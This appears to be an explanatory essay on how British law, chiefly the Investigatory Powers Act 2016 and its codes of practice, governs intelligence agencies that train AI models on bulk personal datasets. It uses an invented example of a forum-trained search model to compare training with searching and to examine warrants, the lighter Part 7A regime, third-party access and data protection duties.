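# Oversight of intelligence agencies that train AI models on bulk personal data

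## How training a model differs from searching a dataset

Besides information on people they suspect, intelligence agencies hold bulk personal datasets. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines such a dataset as a set of information that includes personal data about a number of people, most of whom are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the agencies. According to the main code of practice under that Act, *Intelligence services’ retention and use of bulk personal datasets* (2025), these datasets are typically too large to process by hand. The definition covers telephone directories and the electoral roll, including the roll's entries for voters who have since died.

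The barrister David Anderson's report for the government, *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), repeats a 2015 list of what the agencies hold: travel records, financial records, population data such as passport details, directories similar to telephone books, commercial data about companies and the people in them, and files from police forces and other intelligence agencies. The agencies had used such material for about a century before a parliamentary committee revealed the practice in March 2015. The committee's chair later called the full list "pretty mundane". Most of the datasets contain basic biographical details, though Anderson confirmed that a small proportion hold material comparable to the content of people's communications.

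Three agencies are involved. MI5, formally the Security Service, works mainly on threats inside the UK; MI6, the Secret Intelligence Service, gathers intelligence abroad; GCHQ intercepts communications and defends against cyber attack. Several other bodies authorise, advise or check them:

- A minister issues the warrant for a dataset under the main regime, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it (the "double lock").
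- The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) houses those judges and inspects how more than 600 public authorities use their powers, according to a ministerial statement on the parliamentary-records site Parallel Parliament (2025).
- The Technology Advisory Panel advises the commissioners on changing technology but, as IPCO explains, cannot constrain their decisions.
- The Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of parliamentarians, oversees the agencies' operations, policy, spending and administration.
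- The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is the court that hears complaints against the agencies, partly in secret.
- The Information Commissioner's Office oversees compliance with data protection law, and a board-run Information Commission is taking its place, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood describes in *The ICO at a turning point*.

### A query

Consider an invented example in which a British agency has copied 40 million posts, about 40 gigabytes of text, from a public internet forum. An analyst at the agency wants to use the posts to investigate a man suspected of buying gun parts. An engineer there wants to use them to train a search model with 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model does with its input.

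The analyst has a username from a seized phone. This example assumes for now that an ordinary warrant covers the forum data (which British power applies is a separate question). Before searching, she must decide whether the search is necessary for one of the operational purposes written into the warrant and whether it is proportionate, which includes considering whether a less intrusive method would work. She records the purpose and her reasons. Her search for the username returns 212 posts, about one in every 190,000, and she reads only those.

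Under the main code, auditors should periodically check that staff searched for purposes the minister had accepted as necessary. Where appropriate, they must also check the written justifications. The agency must report any breach of the safeguards to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. It should also train staff to write queries that return few results and, if necessary, it should limit how many analysts can use a particular dataset.

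These controls assume that the intrusion lies in holding a dataset and in staff accessing it. IPCO's annual report for 2017 distinguished between the two and gave a search for a specific person as an example of access. The government's published case for the power in 2016, which Anderson quotes, similarly says that analysts look only at the minority of intelligence interest, by "asking specific questions of the data". MI5 likewise describes bulk datasets as a way to connect information in an investigation and focus on those who threaten national security.

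Search software commonly goes through every record in advance to build an index, so mechanically a query depends on all 40 million posts. Agencies can also run analyses that don't start with a name, such as looking for anomalies, grouping similar records or mapping who is linked to whom. Anderson concluded in an earlier review, in 2016, that there was no practical alternative to bulk datasets for pattern analysis and anomaly detection. Still, a username search returns only the matching posts, so the analyst sees nothing about the other authors.

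### A training run

The engineer's work takes longer and has more stages. GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security*, a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI, describes these stages plainly. A search model trained on the forum would go through much the same sequence.

The engineer first collects text that resembles what the finished model will have to handle, such as slang, spelling mistakes and people switching language mid-sentence. She is not interested in who wrote it. Anderson says more generally that training data must be representative of the material on which the agency will use the model, and plentiful enough to keep bias down. The collected text often includes personal data, even when nobody wants it for its own sake.

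Then she cleans the data by removing duplicates, adverts and broken text. She might replace phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders, or leave them in because real messages contain them. She also sets aside 400,000 posts for testing, which leaves 39.6 million for training.

Some models need labels, which are answers supplied by people. GCHQ gives the example of retina scans that a medical expert has tagged as healthy or diseased. For a search model, the labels might be pairs of a question and a post that answers it, or of an English sentence and its Arabic equivalent. Staff have to read posts to make these pairs, so people inspect some of the data even though there is no suspect. IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel suggests asking how much human inspection a project involves, and whether labelling reveals anything sensitive that the purpose does not require. This suggestion appears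 in the panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), which is advice and not IPCO policy. Other models need no labels. GCHQ gives the example of software that learns from unlabelled records what normal activity on a computer network looks like, so that it can flag abnormal activity.

The training itself consists of many small corrections. In one common recipe the software hides some words in each post, has the model predict them, and measures the error. It does this for a batch of posts, say 1,000, and then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error:

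θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₀₀₀) / 1000

Here θ stands for the 2 billion parameters, g₁ for the direction in which the error on the first post rises fastest, and η for the small step size. Every post in the batch contributes a term to the sum. One pass through 39.6 million posts takes 39,600 such adjustments, and engineers often make several passes. After three passes, each post has entered the calculation three times, whether its author was a suspected arms dealer or a person under no suspicion. A shorter stage then uses the labelled pairs to train the model to turn a question and a matching post into similar lists of numbers, so that a search can match meaning as well as spelling.

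Testing uses the posts that the engineer held back. GCHQ calls this validation on "fresh data", and it shows whether the model does well only on the examples used to train it. If the results are good enough, the model goes into service. An analyst can then use it on intercepted messages or the contents of a seized laptop, even if they have no connection to the forum or its users.

A model also usually needs more than one training run. GCHQ notes that performance drifts as the world changes. A detector that was good at spotting malicious software several years ago will have fallen behind unless someone has updated it. The advisory panel points out that one concept may lead to several models, each used in several operations. It also asks about "model chains", in which the results of one model go directly into the training data of another with no person in between.

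### The models that officials have described

In one of the two real cases Anderson disclosed, GCHQ's AI researchers used bulk personal datasets to build a semantic language search model, which searches by meaning. They then applied it to other data held under warrant, searching for key words in English and a foreign language at the same time. Analysts who did not know the foreign language could sort documents written in it, so more analysts could work on foreign material. The invented forum project is a version of this case.

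The other case came from MI5, which told Anderson's team that datasets accessed under the Act can help develop detectors for images of national security concern. Analysts label pictures, engineers use them to train models to recognise firearms, and the models then direct the analysts to the most promising images. Anderson does not make clear whether the pictures came from bulk personal datasets or from material MI5 had obtained under other powers. His short descriptions of the two projects show that agencies train models on data of this kind. However, they include no record counts or error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well or how intrusively the agencies do this.

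He did not present either project as new. The agencies had for many years used machine learning for translation, audio processing and finding items of interest in huge datasets, mostly to sort material before a person looked at it.

More recent official statements discuss the practice more directly but give less detail about projects. *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code of practice for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, lists "building and testing machine learning models" as an example of capability development, the official term for making tools rather than investigating people. The code treats training as an ordinary use of bulk data but does not reveal which models exist. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements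 for its account of the agencies' AI. It concluded that the agencies work with few guardrails. That is hard to establish from outside, though the difficulty of finding evidence shows how little information is public.

### What changes for an overseer

Anderson wrote that when the agencies build models, they are "using the structure and attributes of the whole dataset" to make tools, rather than searching it for individual records of intelligence interest. This seems right as a description of purpose, and it is a good reason to think that training can intrude less than a search. The engineer does not care who wrote any given post, and nobody needs to read the posts outside the labelled sample. GCHQ reports a related argument, that software reduces intrusion because analysts review less personal data themselves.

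But an overseer cannot stop there, because most of the controls on a query no longer work when the request covers the whole dataset. The analyst had to justify looking up one man, whereas the engineer gives a single justification for using 39.6 million posts, without considering any individual's situation. Advice to frame queries narrowly has no obvious counterpart in training either. A good search returns few results, but a model generally improves with more text and more varied text, so the engineer has a legitimate technical reason to ask for everything. The nearest substitute is probably the advisory panel's question of whether the project could manage with less data, and testing the answer takes some statistical knowledge.

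Searching and training also leave different records. An inspector who reads the analyst's log can ask why she searched for this man, and might catch a colleague who had looked up a former partner. A log of the training run would list files, settings and hours of computing. Even if it were complete and accurate, the inspector might learn little from it about whether the agency should have used those posts, or what the model is for. However, GCHQ says it assesses necessity and proportionality when it uses operational data to train and test software, and again when it applies the software, and makes the assessments available for IPCO to audit.

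Training also leaves behind a different product from searching. The analyst's 212 posts sit in a case file, where someone can find and delete them. The engineer has a model that colleagues can copy, adapt or use to build other models long after the agency has deleted the posts. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 4 gigabytes, a tenth of the size of the text. GCHQ's paper describes training data as "baked in" to the result. How literally true this is depends partly on memorisation, which means storing particular records closely enough that they can be recovered. Even a model that had memorised nothing would still be a lasting product of everyone's posts.

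Training a model on a dataset may harm people who were never in it. Suppose the forum had few users who wrote in a particular dialect. Years later, in an operation with its own warrant, the model might misjudge messages in that dialect and push an innocent woman's emails to the top of an analyst's list, even though she never used the forum. The authorisation for the forum data would not mention her, and the later warrant might not explain how the model became unreliable. CETaS (2023), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, designed its framework for assessing intrusion to cover collection, training, testing and use together, so the same assessor would at least consider both the forum data and the later operation.

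IPCO (2025) has told the authorities it inspects that it mainly wants to understand how AI may increase the number of people they can investigate, and how it may change the intrusion on those people and on bystanders. A faster search model could do both even if it made no errors, because analysts could open more cases. Anderson thought the Act might need to shift its focus from how agencies acquire and keep bulk data towards how they use it, and to address the unfairness that a biased or poorly trained model can cause, as well as privacy.

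## Finding which British legal power covers the training data

An agency that wants to train a model on 40 million forum posts needs authority to keep the posts and, probably, separate authority to use them. The Investigatory Powers Act contains no rule about machine learning, so an overseer has to fit the training run into provisions that Parliament wrote about storing data and reading it. Four questions sort most cases:

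1. Do the posts make up a bulk personal dataset? If not, the dataset rules don't apply.
2. Did the agency obtain them under another warrant in the same Act, such as an interception warrant? If so, the rules for that warrant normally govern them.
3. Does the agency hold the data itself? It then needs a warrant under Part 7, or an authorisation under Part 7A if people could have little or no expectation of privacy in the data.
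4. Does an outside body hold the data and give the agency special access? Part 7B then applies.

Posts on a public forum may well qualify for the lighter rules in Part 7A. If they don't, the agency has to use Part 7.

### Whether the posts are a bulk personal dataset

The forum posts easily meet the first part of the definition in section 199 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, because most of the people who wrote them are unlikely to interest the agency. To fit the definition, the set must also be one that the agency keeps electronically "for analysis" as part of its work.

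The Act does not define "analysis", but training is analysis in the ordinary sense because a training run calculates something from every post. If training did not count as analysis, an agency could keep any dataset without a warrant as long as only software used it.

A more promising way to avoid the rules is to change the data. *Intelligence services’ retention and use of bulk personal datasets*, the main code, allows an agency to process a new set until it no longer meets the definition of a bulk personal dataset. Its example is deleting records until most of what remains concerns people of potential interest. That suits an investigation but would leave the engineer with too little text. She would probably prefer to remove the usernames and keep everything else. But people mention their jobs, home towns and illnesses in forum posts, and information about an identifiable person is still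 personal data without a name. An overseer could reasonably ask the agency to try to identify who wrote a sample of the posts before accepting that the rules no longer apply.

### Data from interception and other warrants

Section 201 exempts a dataset from Parts 7 and 7A if the agency obtained it under another warrant or authorisation in the Act. The main code gives the example of an intercepted email with a large file of personal information attached. The interception rules govern that file, even though the same file from another source would need a dataset warrant. The exemption does not cover powers in other statutes, so an agency that acquires a dataset through an informant or through a property warrant under the Intelligence Services Act 1994 still needs authority under Part 7 or Part 7A to keep it.

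A minister can reverse the exception with a direction under section 225, which a Judicial Commissioner must approve. The direction moves the dataset into Part 7 or Part 7A, and nobody can revoke it. A minister cannot give a direction for data obtained under a bulk acquisition warrant. The *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice* (2025) explains that this warrant authorises an agency to obtain communications data from a telecommunications operator and select from it. An engineer who wanted to train a model on call records obtained this way would have to follow the bulk acquisition rules.

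An overseer should read a section 225 direction closely because it can loosen the controls. Staff looking for someone known to be in the British Islands need a targeted examination warrant to select the content of messages collected in bulk. Part 7 has no such general requirement, although a minister can impose a similar condition on a particular dataset. The direction may also keep some of the original rules, so the overseer needs to check which ones the agency proposed to drop and why.

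It is harder to say whether an agency may train on intercepted messages without a direction. Section 17 of the Act allows targeted warrants for "testing or training activities". "Training" here means training staff, but "testing" includes developing systems. Under a targeted interception warrant, those systems must relate to intercepting messages or obtaining the data attached to them. Under a targeted examination warrant, they must relate to selecting content for examination, which is a fair description of what a search model does.

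Part 6, which governs bulk interception, has no equivalent wording. An agency could argue that it needs none, because software that learns from messages does not select any of them for a person to read. The opposing argument is that Parliament could have authorised the development of tools under Part 6 too, but did so only for targeted warrants. Part 6 also limits copying to the minimum necessary for authorised purposes and requires the agency to destroy material once there are no relevant grounds for keeping it. A training set is another copy, and engineers often want to keep it for years.

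The second argument seems slightly stronger, but neither is conclusive. The *Interception of communications code of practice* (2025) gives the procedures for targeted and bulk interception. An agency that trains on bulk intercepts should therefore be able to show an overseer the provision of Part 6, the passage of the code and the purpose in its warrant that it relies on. A general statement that the agency collected the messages lawfully would not show which legal power covers the training data.

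### Warrants under Part 7

Part 7 offers two kinds of warrant. A class warrant covers all datasets of a described type, such as travel data, if they are similar enough for a minister to assess together. A specific warrant covers one dataset and can also cover its later replacements, so the engineer could retrain her model on next year's copy of the forum without a new warrant.

Both kinds of warrant normally last 12 months and go through a two-stage approval called the double lock. The minister must personally decide that the warrant is necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic well-being connected with national security, and that what it authorises is proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner then reviews those conclusions, applying the principles a court would use in judicial review. In an urgent case, the minister can issue a specific warrant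 before this review, and the commissioner has until the end of the third working day after it is issued to approve or refuse it.

Under a class warrant, the commissioner might approve "travel data" without learning that an engineer plans to train a model on it. Under section 202, an agency cannot rely on a class warrant if it considers that the dataset includes protected data or health records, or that a substantial proportion of it is sensitive personal data, such as information about political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Data from a forum about politics or illness would probably need a specific warrant for this reason alone.

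Section 202 also excludes datasets that raise "novel or contentious issues", but the novelty has to arise from the nature of the dataset or how someone created it. A new use, such as training a model, does not obviously make a familiar travel dataset novel, so this exclusion may not bring training before a judge. The agency can still apply for a specific warrant, and the main code suggests doing so where a dataset raises particular issues that a minister should consider. An overseer could press the agency to treat its first large training project on any class of data as such a case.

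Protected data is, roughly, the private substance of a dataset. The definition excludes non-private information, technical data that a system needs to function, and identifying details that someone could separate from the rest without revealing its meaning. A traveller's name and passport number are usually not protected, but the text of a private email is. The code treats websites as a possible example of non-private information, but it also describes an "internet dataset with minimal privacy settings", open to a very large group of users, as protected data of low intrusiveness. The forum's public pages and its members-only boards might therefore be classified differently, and private messages between members would almost certainly be protected.

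If the warrant allows examination, it must also list the operational purposes for which staff may select data. These purposes come from a central list kept by the heads of the three agencies, and a minister must approve each entry. "National security" alone is too vague to qualify, but a warrant may include every purpose on the list. The Intelligence and Security Committee receives a copy of the list every three months, and the prime minister reviews it at least once a year. The government does not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether any purpose covers building models. If none does, the agency can ask a minister to approve a new one and add it to the warrant. A Judicial Commissioner must normally agree before the change to the warrant takes effect.

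### Whether training counts as examination

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires separate authority to retain a dataset and to examine it. Section 263 defines the examination of material "obtained under a warrant" as people reading, looking at or listening to it. Under that definition, the training run is not examination, because software processes the posts without anyone reading them.

The engineer could then train her model under a warrant that authorised retention only. The main code describes such warrants as suitable when a dataset needs more work before anyone can examine it, or when the agency has to keep it but does not currently need to examine it. These warrants do not have to list operational purposes. Oddly, an analyst would need more authority to find 212 posts than an engineer would need to use 39.6 million.

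A reasonable argument against this reading is that an agency usually obtains a bulk personal dataset by other means and needs the Part 7 warrant only to keep or examine it. The dataset is then not material "obtained under a warrant", so the definition may not apply. The main code applies the definition to bulk personal datasets anyway, and a court may take the code into account, but the code cannot change the Act. Without the definition, "examine" would have its ordinary meaning, which can include analysis by software. Part 7B supports this wider meaning, because it describes an agency that "examines the set electronically" without obtaining it.

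In most projects an overseer can avoid the dispute, because staff read posts when they label examples, check that the cleaning worked or look into the model's mistakes. That is examination on either reading, so the agency needs a warrant that allows it. A project without labels, in which software does all the cleaning and testing, is harder. It would be sensible for the overseer to insist on authority to examine there too, since otherwise an agency could reduce its legal obligations by automating more of the work.

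### What the rules on selection control

Even a warrant that allows examination does little to control training, because most of the safeguards in Part 7 apply when someone selects data. Under section 221, the minister must have arrangements in place to ensure that any selection meets tests of purpose, necessity and proportionality. Deliberately selecting data in breach of those tests is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

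A search for a username is plainly a selection, but the wording does not settle whether the engineer also makes one by taking the whole dataset. If she does, the rules apply to that single decision; otherwise, they do not apply at all.

The extra protections for sensitive material depend even more on search terms. If a dataset contains letters or emails, a minister will ordinarily require staff to get written approval from the minister and a Judicial Commissioner before selecting that content. But the minister can impose this condition only on selection that uses criteria relating to a person known to be in the British Islands. Selecting legally privileged material likewise needs additional approval only if the search criteria are intended or likely to find it. A model could learn from thousands of emails between solicitors and their clients without anyone entering a search term that would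 trigger either safeguard.

Removing privileged and other especially sensitive material before training would be a better protection, and a minister could consider the lack of this step when deciding whether the warrant was proportionate. The application is therefore the overseer's best opportunity to control the project. The agency must present its case fairly and make reasonable efforts to include information that weakens it. If the application says only that staff will examine the dataset for certain purposes, the overseer should also ask for a description of the training.

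The main code also makes later use of the data difficult to control. Once staff have selected data for an operational purpose, the agency may use and keep it for any statutory purpose if that is necessary and proportionate. The analyst's 212 posts could become training examples for a model unrelated to the gun investigation. An inspector who looked only at her original search would not discover this.

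### How much preparation can come first

An agency doesn't always know what it has received, so section 220 allows an initial examination in which staff decide whether a set is a bulk personal dataset, whether to keep it and which authority they need. They have three months for a set created in the UK and six months for one created abroad.

It is not obvious where a scraped dataset was created. People around the world wrote the forum posts, perhaps on a website hosted overseas, but the agency assembled the set by copying them. If it did so in the UK, the three-month period seems to fit better.

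The period begins when the head of the agency, or an official acting for the head, first believes that the set may include personal data about many people who are mostly of no interest to the agency. They would normally believe this from the start of a planned scrape. But the main code allows some processing, such as decrypting files, translating them or separating the set from a larger one, before the period begins if staff need it to form a view. An overseer should therefore ask when the agency received the data as well as when the period began.

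During the initial examination, the agency may also do technical work to make the dataset ready for use as soon as authorisation arrives. Converting file formats, removing duplicates and building an index seem to count as preparation. Training a model to recognise firearms does not, because that is a use of the dataset. The forum search model is a harder case, because the engineer could say that analysts need it to search the posts by meaning. But she also plans to use it on seized laptops and intercepted messages, which has nothing to do with making the forum data usable.

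The code confines initial examination of the data to limited purposes, and building a general tool is not one of them. An agency would therefore have a weak case for training a model before authorisation, even though the code's ban on examining the data for "investigations or operations" during that period does not mention capability development. The agency also has little practical need to start early, since it can apply for a warrant before it obtains the data and has time to do so in a planned project such as the forum scrape.

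### Data left with a third party

The agency may be able to train a model without copying the data, by sending its training software to a company's servers, running it on the company's records and taking away the finished model. Part 7B covers this kind of access if it is electronic, the agency arranged it directly with the holder and it is not generally available to others. The holder can be a business, a government department or a foreign body, but not another UK intelligence agency.

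A Part 7B warrant also goes through the double lock, but it needs only a general description of the data and does not list operational purposes. Its rules apply to examination as a whole rather than to selection, so they are easier to apply to training. *Intelligence services' use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code for this Part, also allows a minister to weigh intrusion against the agency's need in "capability terms". This is the clearest sign in either code that a minister may approve access for building tools, although access is still expected under that code to benefit investigations or operations.

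Before applying, the agency may inspect the data with no fixed time limit, although it should finish as soon as reasonably practicable. It may also run output from the third party's dataset through its own systems, but only to assess the value of the data. Training a small trial model could arguably be part of that assessment, but keeping the model and putting it into service would go beyond it.

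Some access falls outside Part 7B. The third-party code excludes anything generally available, such as online newspapers and company records, including services open to ordinary commercial customers. It also excludes cases where a company's own employee examines the data and reports back. By the same reasoning, an agency would apparently not need a dataset warrant if it asked a company to train a model on the company's customer records and deliver only the model, though the code does not discuss that arrangement. An overseer should at least ask who chose the data, who wrote the training software and who controlled the run, because the project would fall under Part 7B if an agency employee operated the company's system for the agency's purposes.

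Access under Part 7B may also be impossible to audit properly. The only records of what the software read may be on the company's computers, and this Part imposes duties only on the agencies. The dataset can change after the minister has issued the warrant, and the agency may not know when a supplier has added or removed information. An inspector who arrived a year later might be unable to establish what data the model was trained on. One remedy would be to require the agency to obtain a fixed list of the training files, or a copy of the logs, before the run begins.

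Careful auditing would also take staff time. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the new Parts 7A and 7B among the duties IPCO has taken on without extra funding. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before.

### Models bought already trained

The dataset rules are less likely to cover training when an agency buys a finished model. Section 199 applies when an agency obtains a set of information that includes personal data. If a supplier trained a language model on public posts and sold the agency only the parameters, the agency never obtained the posts. Section 199 could still cover the purchase if personal data about enough people could be recovered from the model, regardless of how the supplier trained it.

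This is likely to matter more often than special access to a company's data. Anderson found that commercial products could meet many of the agencies' computing needs, so they could concentrate on tools they could not buy. An agency might buy a general language model and adapt it with a much smaller amount of its own data. The dataset rules would cover the adaptation but not the supplier's original training, even if the supplier had used far more personal information.

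Such a purchase is not always a loophole. An agency that buys a product sold to thousands of businesses has not caused the supplier's training, and requiring a warrant for each purchase would achieve little. It is different if the agency commissioned the model, chose the training data or supplied some of it. IPCO's report mentions a framework its inspectors use to identify AI cases within their oversight, and it seems obvious that they should ask where a bought model came from. A contract could require the supplier to list its data sources and disclose any training done specially for the agency.

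### What data protection law adds

Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies to the agencies' own processing of personal data, whichever of these routes they use. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storing, altering and using it. Training on personal data therefore counts as processing even if nobody reads the data, so the dispute about the meaning of "examination" does not arise under Part 4. If a company trains a model on an agency's behalf, Part 4 may also apply to that work.

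Under Part 4, the agency must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and for specified purposes. The data must be relevant, accurate and not excessive, and the agency must keep it securely and for no longer than necessary. For the forum project, the rule against excessive data would require the engineer to explain why she needs 40 million posts rather than 4 million. People also have the right to ask for their data, object to its use and seek its correction or erasure.

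Under the national security exemption in section 110, an agency need not follow most of the data protection principles, including those on fairness, purpose and excessive data, or give effect to people's rights, where safeguarding national security requires it. The exemption can also remove the duty to report data breaches to the Information Commissioner and many of the Commissioner's enforcement powers. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption is needed, though a person directly affected can appeal to a tribunal.

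The agency can rely on the exemption only for the particular provisions of Part 4 where it needs it, and secrecy about a project does not by itself justify letting an engineer use excessive data. The processing must still be lawful and meet one of the conditions listed in the Act, with a further condition for sensitive data. The separate duty to keep data secure also remains, as does the duty under section 103 to consider, before a proposed type of processing begins, how it would affect people's rights. An overseer can ask for that assessment even when the agency has claimed every exemption open to it, and should expect it to predate the training run.

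## Deciding whether the lighter British rules apply

Part 7A of the Investigatory Powers Act lets an agency keep and use a bulk personal dataset without a minister's warrant if the people in it could have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 added this Part, and most of that Act took effect in October 2024. The public pages of a large, well-known forum could plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether a plan to use a more private dataset only for building models can make that dataset qualify. Under the government's code of practice it sometimes can, but IPCO has warned that a model's purpose can also count against the agency.

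### Why the agencies wanted lighter rules

For his 2023 review, Anderson and his team spent long periods at each of the three agencies to see how they obtained dataset warrants under Part 7. At MI5, the median time from identifying a dataset to a judge's approval of a new class or specific warrant was over three months. MI5 hoped that simpler paperwork would halve that time. Adding a dataset to an existing class warrant could be quick.

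The agencies complained less about the double lock, which they called "reasonably efficient", than about the work before and after it. Staff had to check each dataset for protected data, often by hand, before they could apply for the right kind of warrant. They then usually needed a specially built system to hold the data and record why anyone had selected something from it. Checking a neat table of names might not take long, but engineers also wanted text from billions of web pages, which nobody could read in full. Such text is a standard source for training models in industry and universities.

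Training also suffered because engineers work by trial and error and often need to swap one dataset for another, which is slow if each swap needs new authority. The agencies' commercial partners could use the same commonplace datasets freely. According to Anderson, delays could make a model lose its advantage over rivals or lead engineers to train it on too little data. The agencies also told him that bright data scientists, who are hard to recruit, were baffled at having to spend months getting warrants for standard open-source material. *UK intelligence agencies lobbying the government to weaken surveillance laws for AI*, an article in the trade publication Computing that repeated a Guardian story, described the agencies' campaign as an effort to relax safeguards that the agencies felt restricted AI training.

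MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of the bulk personal datasets they held would qualify for a lighter regime, while GCHQ estimated closer to 8%. Likely candidates included news articles, academic papers, online encyclopaedias, podcasts and material from video-sharing sites. The agencies originally proposed to approve these datasets themselves. An analyst would fill in a simple form, and a senior manager, outside the analyst's line management where practicable, would sign it.

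### The objections and Anderson's condition

The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty opposed any weakening of the rules. Anderson reports that they considered the existing safeguards "minimal" and "wholly inadequate". Privacy International argued that no change in technology since 2016 had stopped Part 7 from achieving its aims. Liberty also rejected the Act's bulk powers in principle.

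The agencies could fairly point out that companies and police forces needed no such warrants to hold the same newspaper archive. But an agency can combine the archive with intercepted messages, and can obtain some datasets by means that would be unlawful for anyone else. Anderson accepted that these differences could justify special rules for the agencies, but doubted that the rules needed to be so burdensome for material that anyone could read.

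Delay is a weaker argument for changing the law if an agency can reduce it by improving its own paperwork. Anderson wanted the agencies to do that first, but he concluded that they could not fix the basic structure without an amendment. He had seen cases, most strikingly at MI6, where slow authorisation damaged an operation or prevented work with a partner. The public version of his report gives too little detail for an outsider to judge how often this happened or how serious it was.

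He also learned that no minister or Judicial Commissioner had ever refused an agency's application to renew a dataset warrant. The agencies may have asked to renew only the warrants they could justify, or the reviewers may rarely have found enough in the applications to disagree with. The record fits either explanation, so it does not establish that the agencies could safely do without outside approval.

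Anderson supported the lighter regime on condition that a Judicial Commissioner decided whether a dataset, or a class of datasets, belonged in it. He reasoned that the agencies would always have an interest in classifying data as less private, so someone outside them should check their classifications. He also wanted a minister to authorise each class. Parliament kept the commissioner but gave the minister's role to the heads of the agencies, so Part 7A has less political accountability than Anderson recommended.

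### The privacy test

The test is in section 226A, which opens Part 7A, *Bulk personal dataset authorisations*. A dataset qualifies if its nature is such that the people concerned "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy" in the data. The agency must consider all the circumstances, including five factors in particular. The code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets*, gives an example of how each might help an agency's case:

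- **The nature of the data.** A public telephone directory contains little that anyone would expect to keep private.
- **Whether the people made the data public or agreed to its publication.** People might have answered a survey knowing that the organisers would publish the results.
- **Whether an editor or a professional standard controlled publication.** News articles have normally been through some responsible review.
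- **How widely known the data is.** Court proceedings might have made a dataset public and led to discussion of it.
- **How far others have already used it in public.** Data scientists in industry or universities might have worked with it for years.

An agency cannot just count the factors in its favour. During Anderson's review, the agencies and his team discussed whether satisfying one criterion should be enough for the lighter rules to apply. He thought this could produce unjust results, and gave the hypothetical example of hackers leaving highly sensitive records in an obscure part of the dark web. The records would be publicly available, even though the people in them had never agreed to their release and few others knew they were there. In 2015 a similar leak exposed the names, home addresses and card transactions of users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs.

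Under the code, an agency can also consider which country the data came from, since some countries routinely publish land or company ownership records that others keep private. If it does, it must explain in the authorisation why the country matters. The code mentions places where datasets about citizens' lives are available on public forums, free or for a fee. An overseer should be careful with that example, because a trade in leaked records doesn't mean that the people in them have stopped caring about their privacy.

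A dataset can qualify even if a small amount of it is more private. The code allows this because a full check may be impossible, and it calls for a "proportionate approach" to large datasets. If the agency suspects that a dataset contains more private data, the application should explain why the agency needs to keep that data and what safeguards it proposes.

For the forum, "small" could still mean many people. Suppose staff read 3,000 randomly chosen posts and find nothing private. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the sample size, or one post in 1,000. Among 40 million posts, up to about 40,000 could therefore be private. The sample is useful evidence about the forum as a whole, but it might easily miss a small board where people discuss addiction.

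If an analyst later finds data that is too private for Part 7A, the agency must stop using that data as soon as reasonably practicable, then delete it or seek a Part 7 warrant for it. This safeguard works only if someone reads the private posts, and a model can be trained without anyone reading them. The engineer should therefore look for private posts before training, using software to find likely examples and people to check a sample from each board.

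### What a judge approves

Every dataset under Part 7A needs an individual authorisation from the head of the agency or an official acting for the head. A Judicial Commissioner must normally approve the authorisation before it takes effect. But if a commissioner has already approved a category authorisation, which describes a type of dataset, the agency can authorise each matching dataset without further approval. Both kinds of authorisation last 12 months.

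| | Part 7 warrant | Part 7A authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A minister | The head of the agency, or an official acting for the head |
| What a commissioner reviews | Whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate | Whether the data meets the privacy test |
| Prior approval for each dataset | Not if an approved class warrant covers it | Not if an approved category covers it |
| Permitted reasons | National security, serious crime, or economic well-being linked to national security | Any of the agency's statutory functions |
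| Special rules for protected data | Yes | No, because such data should rarely be present |

For a training project, the most important difference is that the commissioner reviews only the agency's conclusion about people's expectation of privacy. Under *Bulk personal datasets*, the agency must still conclude that its plan is necessary and proportionate, that it will keep no more data than it needs and that no less intrusive alternative would work. The commissioner sees this reasoning in an individual application but doesn't review it. If the engineer asked for far more posts than she needed, a commissioner could ask about the excess and must consider the Act's general privacy duties, but the excess would apparently not be a reason to refuse approval if all the posts met the test.

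The official who authorises a dataset within a category should be independent of the applicant's line management, although the code allows exceptions when an opportunity is rare or fleeting. This is better than having the engineer's manager approve her project, but the official still works for an organisation that wants the model. An agency can still choose to ask a commissioner, and the code's example is a novel or contentious authorisation. The first large training run in a category seems a good case for doing so.

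In an urgent case, the agency can authorise a dataset first, and a commissioner must review the decision within three working days. Developing a tool can also count as urgent. In one of the code's examples, an agency needs a way to identify a boat before smugglers use it to bring weapons into Britain. If the commissioner refuses approval, the agency must stop as soon as it can, but what it did under the authorisation remains lawful. A short training run might finish before the commissioner decides. An overseer should not accept a claim of urgency for a general search model, because it isn't a response to an immediate threat.

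### Whether training makes data less private

The five factors concern the data and its history. Paragraphs 4.24 to 4.26 of *Bulk personal datasets* add a further consideration, the agency's intended use of the data. According to the code, intended use will not matter in many cases, but data that would not "routinely" qualify may do so if its sole use is capability development, which includes training models. The agency must then justify relying on that use in the authorisation.

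The code does not set out the reasoning in full. The best case for it seems to be this:

1. A person's reasonable expectation of privacy depends on all the circumstances.
2. The agency's intended use of the data is one of those circumstances.
3. Training a model intrudes less on a person than searching for them, because the engineer does not want to learn anything about them individually.
4. People can therefore reasonably expect less privacy in data that an agency will only use for training.
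5. For some datasets, this lowers the expectation far enough to meet the test.

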